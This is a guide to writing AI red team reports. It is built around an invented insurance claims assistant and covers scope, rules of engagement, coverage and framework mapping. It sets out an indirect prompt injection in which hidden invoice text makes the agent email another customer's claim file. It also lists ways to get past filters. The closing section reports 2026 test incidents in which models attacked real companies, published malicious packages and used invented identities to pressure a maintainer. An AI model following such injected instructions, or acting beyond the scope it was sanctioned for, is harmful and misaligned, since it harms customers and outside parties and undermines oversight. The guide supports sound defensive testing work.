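# How to Structure an AI Red Team Report: Scope, Rules of Engagement, Methodology and Mapping to OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

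## What is an AI red team report, and what does it contain?

An AI red team report describes an authorised attempt to make an AI system fail. It covers what the testers attacked, what the system's owner allowed them to do, how they worked, what they found and how reliable the results are. Its main readers are the engineers who must fix the system and the managers who decide whether to release it or keep it running.

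AI red teaming is authorised, adversarial testing of an AI system to find ways to make it fail or cause harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US military used "red team" in the 1960s for groups that modelled Soviet behaviour. Computer security later adopted the term. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few AI specialists without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise yet held.

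### An invented example: the claims assistant

Take an invented insurer that runs an invented claims assistant. At its centre is a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text, which the insurer rents from an outside supplier. The insurer has built several other components around it:

- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that customers do not see
- a mail reader that turns incoming emails and their attachments into text
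- a search function over policy wordings and handling notes
- a tool that looks up claim records and another that sends email
- a filter that scans incoming messages for suspicious phrases.

The search function uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model answers. The two tools make the assistant an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as producing text. The target system is the exact model, configuration, data sources, tools and safeguards under test. If the insurer changes the model version or the filter, it has a different target system, and old results may no longer hold.

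Many people can write text that the model will read. The claims mailbox is for policyholders, but its address is public, so anyone can write to it, including garages, doctors and lawyers. Claims staff add notes to the records, a small team edits the policy library, and engineers write the system prompt.

The assistant's central weakness is that a stranger can use it to obtain a customer's claim details without stealing a password or breaking into a server. The stranger emails the mailbox and attaches what looks like a repair invoice. The invoice contains an instruction, typed in white on the white page, to look up another customer's claim and email the details to an outside address. The mail reader extracts all the text and passes it to the model, which follows the instruction, requests the record and sends the email.

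This is prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a document or a web page. NIST calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions. A red team plans such attacks from a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, their access and skill, and their goal. Here the attacker is an outsider who has an ordinary email account and no inside knowledge, and who wants someone else's claim details.

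### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system, mostly through technical flaws. A tester at the insurer might discover that the mail reader relies on an outdated file converter, send it a malformed PDF and take control of the server. That flaw would exist even if the insurer had no language model. Drawing on the security literature, Feffer and colleagues contrast penetration testing with red teaming, which begins by modelling an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use.

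The two overlap in practice because an AI system is still an information system. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes software security guidance, keeps the conventional stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, and adds tests of what the model can be made to produce. An AI red team may well report the outdated converter, but a penetration tester who looks only for flaws of that kind will miss the invoice.

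A benchmark evaluation gives every model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, usually by machine. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example of a proof of concept that the industry group MLCommons released in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A program grades the responses and gives each model a score that can be compared with those of other models. Red teamers, by contrast, write prompts for one target and change them as they learn what works. Ofcom notes that this makes the results of two exercises hard to compare.

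Red teaming is more realistic than benchmarking. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft went beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone and imitated real attacks against whole systems, across more than 100 products. The model inside the claims assistant could score very well on a benchmark and still forward the claim file, because the benchmark does not include the insurer's mailbox, records or email tool. Automation has made the line between red teaming and benchmarking less clear, however. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that red teams that run large sets of machine-written attacks against a model are doing something close to benchmarking.

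An audit checks an organisation against stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or its own policy. An auditor might examine evidence that the insurer reviewed access rights to claim records every quarter, as its policy requires. The insurer could pass that audit and still be vulnerable to the invoice attack. A team that expects to pass or fail also has a reason to withhold its doubts, and Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that people who mistake red teaming for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

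### What makes an AI target different

A language model often gives different outputs for the same input, which conventional software rarely does. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that an attack that fails during the test may therefore succeed later in live use. An attack that succeeded may also fail on the next try. The institute advises testers to decide in advance what counts as success and how often they will repeat each attack.

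Those choices determine the attack success rate, the share of attempts that met a success criterion fixed in advance. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. OWASP notes that a model that is right only nine times in ten will sometimes make mistakes with no attacker present, so testers have to separate the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary errors. If the claims assistant sometimes emails the wrong customer without an attack, a single misdirected email during the test is weak evidence that the invoice caused it.

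Attacks on these systems also require no program code. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a system prompt that forbids phishing emails and an attacker who asks the model to ignore the preceding text and write one. This can work because the software combines the operator's instructions and the user's text into one input, and the model has to infer from the text which to follow. Filters for forbidden words stop only some of these attacks, because an attacker can write the request in Morse code or Pig Latin, split a telltale word into pieces, or put the request in an image if the model reads images. No team can try every wording. The institute advises choosing tests according to the real risks of the system's domain, so a reader needs to know which attacks the team chose and why.

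The assistant can cause harm through what it says or what it does. It might wrongly tell a customer that the policy excludes flood damage, and the customer might then act on that answer. It might also email a claim file to a stranger, which does harm even if nobody reads the assistant's reply. NIST found similarly harmful actions when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In some cases, hijacking attacks tricked these models into sending phishing emails, running malware and leaking login credentials more easily than they tricked the leading US models.

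Some types of harm leave more room than others to dispute a judge's decision. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues separated risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from risks that nearly everyone considers unacceptable, such as the disclosure of private information. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the agreed kind. The leaked claim file is the agreed kind, and the email is the evidence. A report on offensive replies needs to define "offensive" so that readers can interpret its numbers.

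### The parts of a complete report

The parts below run from the main result to the evidence behind it. The right-hand column shows what each part would contain for the invented claims assistant.

| Part | What it is for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | Gives decision-makers the main result and the most urgent repair | An outsider can obtain another customer's claim details by email |
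| 2. Target and scope | Identifies the target system and the scope, the agreed list of what the team tests and what it leaves out | Mailbox, model, tools and filter are in; the model supplier's servers are out |
| 3. Rules of engagement | Records the agreed permissions, prohibitions, stop conditions and contacts | Testers may email the assistant but may use only fictitious customer records |
| 4. Method | Lets another team understand and repeat the work | Threat model, types of attachment, instructions to testers, software |
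| 5. Results | Shows what happened across all attempts, including the failures | Attack success rate for each type of attachment, with the number of attempts |
| 6. Findings | Documents each weakness with evidence, consequences and a proposed remedy | Hidden text in an attachment can trigger the email tool |
| 7. Framework mapping | Attaches identifiers from published frameworks to findings or tests | Entries for prompt injection and for the loss of data |
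| 8. Limitations | Tells the reader what the test cannot show | The team did not try attachments in other languages |
| 9. Fixes and retest | Records the repairs and whether they worked | A member of staff now approves email to new addresses |
| 10. Appendices | Hold the detailed evidence | Full attack texts, logs, screenshots |

A finding is one documented weakness, while the results cover the whole test. OWASP recommends that each finding include the test case, the evidence, the assessed impact and specific advice on how to fix the weakness. The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants each finding to state why the testers judged the attack a success and whether the system's operator noticed it. This last detail is easy to forget, but it matters to the insurer because a leak that staff spot within minutes differs from one that continues for months. Each finding also has a severity rating, which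 shows how serious it is on a stated scale.

Framework mapping lets different teams describe their findings in the same terms. Three public frameworks are in common use: the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of major risks; MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published by the US research organisation MITRE; and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how organisations manage risk. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal and a technique is a way of reaching it. A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another.

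Limitations belong in the body of the report, where decision-makers will see them. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that reports should name the significant risk areas a team chose not to test, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a test is relevant to their own use.

The section on fixes will often be empty in the first version of the report because the repairs come later. After a fix, the testers run a retest, which repeats the original attacks and variants of them. The variants matter because the insurer could block the exact sentence the testers hid in the invoice but leave every paraphrase of it working. Someone at the insurer has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the fixes.

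Different people can write the ten parts. Under the Japanese procedure, the people who ran the attacks report the technical results, and the managers responsible for the system then prepare a final report that adds the consequences for the business. Testers can show that a claim file leaked, but the insurer knows better how much the leak would cost.

### Guidance, and a term that remains vague

No single format for an AI red team report is mandatory. Some agreements require red teaming, but a duty to test does not determine how to write up the results. OWASP cites one example, Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which obliges start-ups to run red teaming exercises.

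The lack of a common form was part of an early criticism of red teaming. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises and found that "red-teaming" covered very different activities. Crowdworkers on some projects spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers mentioned six or seven months of work before a release. Some teams had a specific target, such as risks to national security, and others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some early efforts were closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Only three of the six exercises came with public examples of the harmful behaviour found. Feffer and colleagues still thought the work useful, since every exercise had exposed problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They objected to treating red teaming as an answer to every safety concern, which they said verged on "security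 theater", and drew up a list of questions for teams to answer before, during and after a test.

Much more guidance exists now. Ofcom's 2024 paper contains good practices, though Ofcom says it is not formal guidance. OWASP published its process guide in January 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute revised its own in March 2025, and NIST (2025) published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems. OWASP has since added a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an eight-phase method, which was open for public comment in July 2026 according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it.

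A formal international standard is still in development. In April 2025, the standards bodies ISO/IEC registered TS 42119-7, a technical specification on AI red teaming. Its scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The German standards institute DIN still lists it as a project. A companion document, TS 42119-8, covers testing of systems that generate text from text prompts and has reached the working group draft stage.

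The term still has no settled meaning. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), objects that people use "red-teaming" for all kinds of AI testing when it is only one phase of a larger process. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and provides the most detailed evidence of how widely practice still varies. Engagements ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some testers received little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others received a taxonomy of harms with criteria for each category.

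The same researchers then tested whether such differences matter. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, varied only the instructions, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk very generally or very specifically than when the description fell in between. The attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human testers. But two teams can evidently report different success rates for the same system because they were given different instructions, so the instructions belong in the method part of the report, next to the results.

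## What was tested, what was left out, and what limited the test?

Two red teams can also disagree because they tested different systems under the same name. The report therefore has to describe the target in enough detail for another team to rebuild it, and state which parts the red team attacked and what limited the attacks.

### Identifying the target

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to begin with diagrams of the system and its network, and trace how information moves between the model and other components. They should also collect the system prompt, the connection settings, details of existing defences, and the versions and permissions of any add-ons. The record for the claims assistant might look like this (all entries are invented).

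| Item | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact identifier and host | "Model M", version dated 17 August 2026, from the supplier's own service |
| System prompt | Version and full text | Version 14, printed in an appendix |
| Sampling settings | Every setting that affects the choice of answer | Temperature 0.2, medium reasoning effort |
| Data sources | Contents and date of the copy | Policy library of 1 October; 200 fictitious claim records |
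| Tools and permissions | What each tool can reach | Lookup reads any claim record; email tool writes to any address |
| Safeguards | Version, and whether on or off in each run | Filter version 3; on in the main runs, off in a separate set |
| Environment | Live system or copy, and how the copy differs | Test copy without the software that reads scanned pages |
| Dates | Start, end and any changes between | 5 to 23 October 2026; no known changes |

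A model name can refer to one fixed version or to whichever version the supplier currently offers, and readers can't tell which from the name alone. Anthropic states in its documentation that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, although the name contains no date. The older short name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that points to the most recent dated version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". Testers should look up which version the name referred to on the day of the test and record its fixed identifier.

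Sampling settings affect which of the model's likely answers the software picks. The model scores each candidate token, which is a word or part of one. The software divides these scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature favours the highest-scoring token. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1. The model may therefore follow an instruction more often at a higher temperature, even if it almost never does so at a low one.

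The settings that testers send do not always take effect. OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings without returning an error. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer also have a setting for how much effort to spend on it. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them.

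The host also affects what was tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven hosting services and nine companies that sell access to their own models. They found that Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have, so a team that attacks a model through OpenAI has not tested what an Azure customer runs. Hosts can also run the same model at different numerical precision, which can alter its answers, and only one of the seven hosting services published the precision it used.

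Testers usually have to rely on the supplier to tell them which model version they tested. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one described in a published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that the deployment hasn't changed.

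### When a hosted model changes during the test

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Suppliers can also change filters, hidden instructions or how requests are routed without changing the name. Abraham and Bucknall call such changes "silent updates" when the supplier does not disclose them.

Suppose the insurer's testers send 40 doctored invoices in the first week, and 12 of them cause a claim file to leak. The supplier updates the model over the weekend, and in the second week only 3 of 40 succeed. The combined rate of 15 in 80, about 19%, describes neither version. If the insurer also adjusted its filter that weekend, nobody can tell whether the filter or the new model caused the improvement.

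*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model connections from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities of the first token, which show how strongly the model favours each candidate. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore averaged the values over 24 samples, compared that average with the average of the next 24, and flagged a change only when the gap was far outside the connection's usual range.

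The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per connection per year. At that average rate, about 5% of three-week tests would encounter a change. The risk depends heavily on the supplier. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none of the 19 OpenAI connections showed a change. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a particular change. The researchers probably missed small changes because their detection threshold was high.

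An hourly check of this kind costs about 14 US cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, so testers have little reason to skip it. However, it works only where the service returns log probabilities, as just 23% of the connections that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter did. On other services, a team can repeat a small fixed set of prompts every morning and compare the answers, but this takes more requests and misses smaller changes. If a change occurs, the report should give the results before and after it separately.

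Suppliers also withdraw models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave developers six months' notice on 2 June 2026 that it would remove three image models. After a model is removed, nobody outside the supplier can rebuild the target, so the original logs are the only way to re-examine the results. The report should therefore include any shutdown date the supplier has announced.

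### The four layers

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* divides testing into four phases, one for each layer of an AI application: the model, the implementation, the system and the runtime. A result from one layer is weak evidence about the others.

Model tests check whether the model on its own produces abuse, reveals its training data or drops its rules when asked. If the supplier's model refuses every hidden instruction in such a test, the insurer still does not know whether it will refuse them when its input also includes the insurer's system prompt, a long email thread and two pages of policy wording. An attack that succeeds in a model test may also fail against the complete system, since the filter might stop it before it reaches the model. OWASP recommends checking whether weaknesses found in the model also appear in the complete system.

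The implementation layer consists of the system prompt, the filters and the documents that the search function fetches. At this layer, testers check whether an instruction in white text in an invoice gets past the filter. They have to email the invoice to the mailbox, because pasting the instruction straight into the model would bypass both the mail reader and the filter. Testers would learn little about the tools even from a perfect result, because the filter might catch every invoice they wrote while the lookup tool would still return any customer's record to any request that got through.

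To find that flaw, testers have to examine the system layer, which includes tools, permissions, servers and third-party software. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted requests directly to the access controls. A rule that exists only in the system prompt offers no firm protection, since an injected instruction can override it. Likewise, the chapter counts a test as failed if the search function returns a document that the user has no right to see, even if the model then declines to use it.

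Weak permissions can cause serious damage even when the model works normally. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft Copilot, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that relied largely on loose search permissions and exposed sensitive data. A test of the model alone would have missed these attacks. But a direct test of the insurer's lookup tool would not show whether a stranger could get the model to call it.

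Runtime tests cover the system in use, including the people who work with it. A claims handler might notice an email to an unknown address, or might have stopped checking the assistant's work months ago. Technical tests cannot show whether handlers would catch such an email, and testing the handlers would not show how often the assistant leaks a file.

The invoice attack passes through several layers of defence. If it succeeds, every defence on that path has failed, but if it is blocked, the team cannot tell which defence stopped it without testing each one separately. This matters when the insurer replaces the filter, because the old filter may have been what stopped the attack.

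### Access and the threat model

Testers usually describe their access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In black-box testing, they can only send inputs and observe outputs, as an outside user would. In white-box testing, they can examine the system's internals. Grey-box testing is somewhere between the two.

For AI systems, "grey-box" has no agreed meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for investigators who have the logs, system prompts, document stores and records of tool use but not the model's weights, typically because the company runs someone else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, such as log probabilities, and the ability to train the model further. The insurer's testers could therefore have grey-box access by the first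 definition but only black-box access by the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to source code, documentation and logs "outside-the-box". A report can avoid this confusion by listing what the testers received for each component.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also recommends deciding separately for each component how much access testers get. Testers can usually test a commercial model only as a black box, but the insurer can give them full details of its own filter, prompt and tools.

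The threat model should justify how much the testers are told. The insurer can justify showing them the filter's rules even though its main attacker is an outsider, which seems to call for black-box testing. The testers have three weeks, while a real attacker can keep trying for months, and knowing the rules makes up for some of that difference. It also makes failed attacks more informative, because if people who have read the rules cannot get past the filter, an outsider will probably struggle too.

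Inside knowledge makes successful attacks harder to interpret, because an outsider might never have found the same wording. The report should therefore state what inside knowledge each successful attack required. The invoice attack required none, and OWASP's AI Exchange includes invisible text among the attacks that any tester should try.

Some attackers start with more access than others. A criminal might take over a garage's mailbox, or a member of the claims staff might plant an instruction in a case note. For applications deeply embedded in a business, OWASP suggests grey-box or "assumed-breach" testing, which begins as if the attacker had already got in. The insurer could give a tester an ordinary staff account and see how much damage they can do by altering one note.

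Access also includes permission to switch safeguards off. Testers leave the filter on to learn what an outsider could achieve today, and turn it off to learn how much the insurer depends on it. The report should present the two sets of results separately, because an attack that worked only with the filter off does not yet threaten customers.

The scope table turns the threat model into a list of components and records what the insurer and the testers agreed before the test. The rules of engagement list what testers must not do to the components in scope. The table's entries are again invented.

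| Component | In scope? | Access and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims mailbox and mail reader | Yes | Outside user; anyone can write to the address |
| Language model | Yes | Inputs and outputs only; the supplier does not share internals |
| System prompt and incoming filter | Yes | Full text and rules, to save the testers time |
| Claim-record lookup | Yes | Direct access, with fictitious records |
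| Email tool | Yes | Direct access; delivers only to addresses the testers control |
| Policy library and search | Yes | Testers may add documents to the test copy |
| Case notes | Yes | One staff account, as an assumed breach |
| Claims handlers' reactions | No | The insurer did not want testers to deceive staff |
| Insurer's servers and file converter | No | A separate penetration test covers them |
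| Supplier's servers and training data | No | The insurer has no authority to permit an attack |

### What limited the test

Every test has constraints, and each one makes some conclusion less certain. The report should state which conclusion each constraint weakens, because the insurer can't act on "time was limited" alone.

Limited time mainly weakens conclusions drawn from failed attacks. If the claims team attacked the policy library for one afternoon without success, it cannot conclude that the library is safe. Long conversations are easy to cut when time is short. OWASP's AI Exchange notes that a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth, so a team that sent only single emails has learned little about email threads.

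The testers' skills determine which weaknesses they are likely to recognise. Many failures in retrieval systems come from broken permissions or poorly configured document readers, and the AI Exchange recommends including people who understand search engineering. A team made up only of prompt writers could miss these failures, so a lack of permission findings in its report would be weak evidence that the permissions work. Without a claims specialist, the team would also be less able to judge whether a wrong answer about flood cover could mislead a customer.

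Limits on queries and spending reduce the number of attempts, which makes rare failures easier to miss and any measured rate less certain. These limits can also distort the results. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced hard spending limits, and requests return an error once a customer reaches one. If the testers' software counts those errors as failed attacks, the system will look safer than it is. Suppliers' usage limits may also rule out flooding the service with requests, in which case the report cannot conclude that the assistant would stay available under attack.

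Missing access makes results harder to explain. Without the supplier's logs, the insurer's testers may not know whether the model refused an instruction or the supplier's filter blocked it. If they do not know what the training data contained, they also cannot check whether the model will leak personal information from it. They cannot rule out a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in the model) either, because black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

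Testing only some languages and input types limits what a team can claim about a filter. The invented team wrote all its attacks in English and hid them in PDFs with readable text. Customers also send photographs of damaged cars and letters in Polish, so the team can't report how the filter handles attacks hidden in those. OWASP recommends repeating the same prompt in every input type the model accepts and comparing the responses.

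Testing a copy of the system protects customers, but the copy may behave differently from the live service. The claims team's copy could not read scanned pages, so the team could not test instructions hidden in a scan. Preparations for the test can also limit its findings. The Japanese guide allows testers to ask for alerts to be suppressed during the exercise, so that false alarms do not overwhelm security staff. With alerts suppressed, the team cannot tell whether the insurer would have noticed the attack.

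Some exclusions come from the client. The insurer ruled out deceiving its claims handlers, so the report cannot show that staff would catch a leak. The supplier's terms may impose others. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. The report should say who imposed each exclusion and why. Under the Japanese guide, the report should also include high-risk scenarios that the team decided not to run.

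### The coverage table

The scope table lists what the team planned to test, and the coverage table lists what it tested. OWASP's AI Exchange advises teams to set minimum coverage in advance, including which layers to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. Otherwise a team can call any amount of work sufficient when time runs out.

The marks need definitions too. In the invented report, "tested" means the team carried out every attack it had planned for that area, and "partly tested" means it carried out only some of them. "Not tested" means the area exists but the team ran no attacks on it. "Not applicable" means the assistant lacks the feature, and the team must give a reason. No mark describes an attack's outcome, so hidden text in PDFs is marked "tested" even though the attack succeeded.

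The team should also state how far it took each attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between pointing out that an attack might work, giving evidence that it probably would, and confirming that it does. In the areas marked "tested" below, the invented team tried to complete the attack.

| Layer | Area | Mark | What the team did, or why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Obeying hidden instructions, filter off | Tested | Ran all planned attacks in English |
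| Model | Offensive or biased replies | Not tested | Gave priority to the loss of customer data |
| Implementation | Hidden text in PDFs, filter on | Tested | Sent all planned invoices through the mailbox |
| Implementation | Languages other than English | Not tested | Had no testers with the languages |
| Implementation | Scans and photographs | Not tested | Lacked the reading software in the test copy |
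| Implementation | Threads of several emails | Partly tested | Stopped at three messages |
| Implementation | Policy library | Partly tested | Added one altered document; left the handling notes alone |
| System | Permissions of the lookup and email tools | Tested | Called both tools directly |
| System | Case notes written by staff | Partly tested | Altered notes on one type of claim |
| System | Insurer's servers and file converter | Not tested | Left to the penetration test |
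| System | Supplier's servers and training data | Not tested | Had no authority or access |
| Runtime | Whether staff notice a leak | Not tested | Excluded by the insurer |
| Runtime | Attacks through other AI agents | Not applicable | The assistant exchanges no messages with other agents |

The "not applicable" mark depends on the system that customers use. The live assistant reads scans, so marking them "not applicable" would be a mistake, even though the team's copy of the system could not read them.

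The AI Exchange advises that "coverage gaps are findings", not just limitations to disclose. Its example is an untested ingestion path, a route by which documents enter the system. A gap reported as a finding gets an owner and a deadline, while nobody has to act on one that appears only in a table near the back of the report.

A finding normally documents a weakness, but an untested route may not have one. If gaps and successful attacks share one list, the insurer may think the testers broke into places they never reached. A long list of hypothetical gaps could also distract from the invoice attack, which the team actually carried out. The report can avoid both problems by numbering the gaps separately, giving them a priority for testing instead of a severity rating, and including only routes that an attacker in the threat model could use.

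For the claims assistant, the report would list scans first. The entry could read: "Gap 1. The live mail reader converts scanned invoices to text, and any outsider can send one. We have not tested whether a hidden instruction in a scan reaches the model. The mail team should install the reading software in the test copy, and we should repeat the invoice attacks there before the insurer relies on the filter."

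## What rules of engagement must be agreed and recorded?

The rules of engagement govern how testers may attack the components in the scope table and who can stop the testing. The insurer and the testers sign these rules before the first attack. The report reproduces them so that readers know what the testers had to avoid and why some attacks are missing.

AI red teams took the practice of agreeing rules of engagement from conventional security testing. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) contains a seven-part template for these rules. According to the guide, they differ from an ordinary test plan because they also authorise acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into one of its systems. In OWASP's new manual, teams set the rules in the first of eight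 phases, according to NeuralTrust.

| Part of the 2008 template | What it covers | What an AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Purpose, scope, assumptions and risks of the test | The risk that a model takes harmful actions during the test |
| 2. Logistics | People, schedule, site and equipment | Accounts with the model supplier; any model that helps to attack |
| 3. Communication | Meetings, emergency contacts, conditions for halting and resuming | Contacts at the supplier; software that halts an agent |
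| 4. Target | Systems that testers may and may not touch | Every tool and data source the model can reach |
| 5. Execution | Allowed and forbidden acts; handling of files and data | Acts that the model performs; illegal or dangerous output |
| 6. Reporting | Content and frequency of reports | Records of prompts and of the model's actions |
| 7. Signatures | The test leader and senior managers | Usually more outside companies that must consent |

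The limits on an AI agent that runs attacks, and on an assistant manipulated by an attack, have to come from their instructions, their permissions and the network they run on. Human testers can read the rules and choose to follow them, but these systems haven't been given the contract.

### Authority and consent

Written authorisation protects the testers as well as the insurer. Most countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission, and a doctored invoice from a contractor looks the same as one from a criminal. Someone who controls the system and its data has to sign the authorisation. At the insurer, the product manager who ordered the test may not have the authority to give testers access to the claim records, which are the head of claims' responsibility. Scarfone and colleagues want at least the test leader and the organisation's senior management to sign. They also suggest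 a one- or two-page letter that testers can show to anyone who challenges them.

The insurer can authorize testing only of what it controls. If part of a system runs on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The claims assistant depends on a model supplier, a cloud host and an email delivery service, each with its own terms. The team should keep a dated copy of any published terms that already allow security testing, since terms change, and it needs a letter of permission from any company whose terms don't.

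If the supplier has not consented to the test, it might flag the attacks as abuse and suspend the account. If the live assistant uses the same account, the suspension would cut off real customers. A separate test account prevents this, provided the supplier knows what it is for.

Outside testers also need a contract with the insurer. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends terms on confidentiality and security measures, a ban on subcontracting, and audits where necessary. The ban matters because a firm that subcontracts the work also passes on the insurer's system prompt and filter rules. The institute also suggests agreeing in advance who is liable if the exercise causes damage.

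### Test copy, accounts and data

Where a test could expose personal details, Scarfone and colleagues suggest using a copy of the system with false data. A copy also helps with AI systems because the effects of an attack can outlast the test. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that hostile input may degrade a system that learns from its users, and advises the parties to discuss beforehand how far they could restore it. Even if the claims assistant learns nothing from its emails, it reads from the policy library, so an altered document in the live library would cause it to misinform customers until someone removed the document.

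Each tester should have a personal account, which the insurer closes when the test ends. If two testers share an account, the logs can't show which of them altered a case note. The testers should also list the email addresses they send from, so that if a real criminal emails the mailbox during the same three weeks, security staff don't dismiss the attack as part of the exercise.

Giving each fictitious claim record a unique invented name lets testers identify which record leaked if a name appears in an outgoing email. Someone should also check that the records are entirely fictitious, because a real claim with the surname changed can still identify the customer.

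### Prohibited actions and limits

Scarfone and colleagues advise stating prohibited activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". "No message may leave the test mail server" meets that standard, unlike "Avoid harm to customers", because anyone with the mail log can check whether it was followed.

The prohibitions must cover the assistant's actions as well as the testers'. A tester who sends an invoice to the test mailbox has not emailed a real person, but the assistant might then do so. The insurer therefore bans both the testers and the assistant from sending real emails, making real payments or publishing anything. It also restricts the email tool to addresses that the testers control, so the ban on real emails does not depend on how the model behaves.

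The rules should also limit how far testers take a successful attack. One fictitious claim file arriving at the testers' address is enough to show the weakness, and extracting the other 199 would add little to the finding.

Limits on traffic and spending protect the supplier's other customers and the insurer's budget. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises against overload attacks on commercial services, including single requests that take an unusual amount of computing. Testers can also cause an overload by accident. If the assistant answers an automatic reply and receives another, the two programs can keep exchanging messages all night. The team's spending cap should be lower than the supplier's, so that testers stop before the supplier's cap triggers error messages that distort the results.

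### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's computers and retrieve hidden text. These exercises normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

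Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which followed a review of 141,006 test runs, describes three cases. An alignment assessment Anthropic published in September added a fourth, from January. The testing firm Irregular had built the exercises. In all four, Anthropic's prompt described the environment as cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could search.

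Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

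The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions by models against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, as the law firm Pinsent Masons also reports.

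| Case | What the model was told | What the environment allowed | Clause or check that would have caught the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all four cases | It had no internet access; no limits on where to search | Open internet access, by mistake | Try to reach an outside address from the test machine before every run |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Its target was an invented company | Access to a real company of the same name | Search for real companies and web addresses before naming a target; list permitted targets |
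| UK AISI | Solve a security challenge; no ban on online deception | Open internet access, on purpose | Allow only approved download sites; prohibit contact with people and publication |

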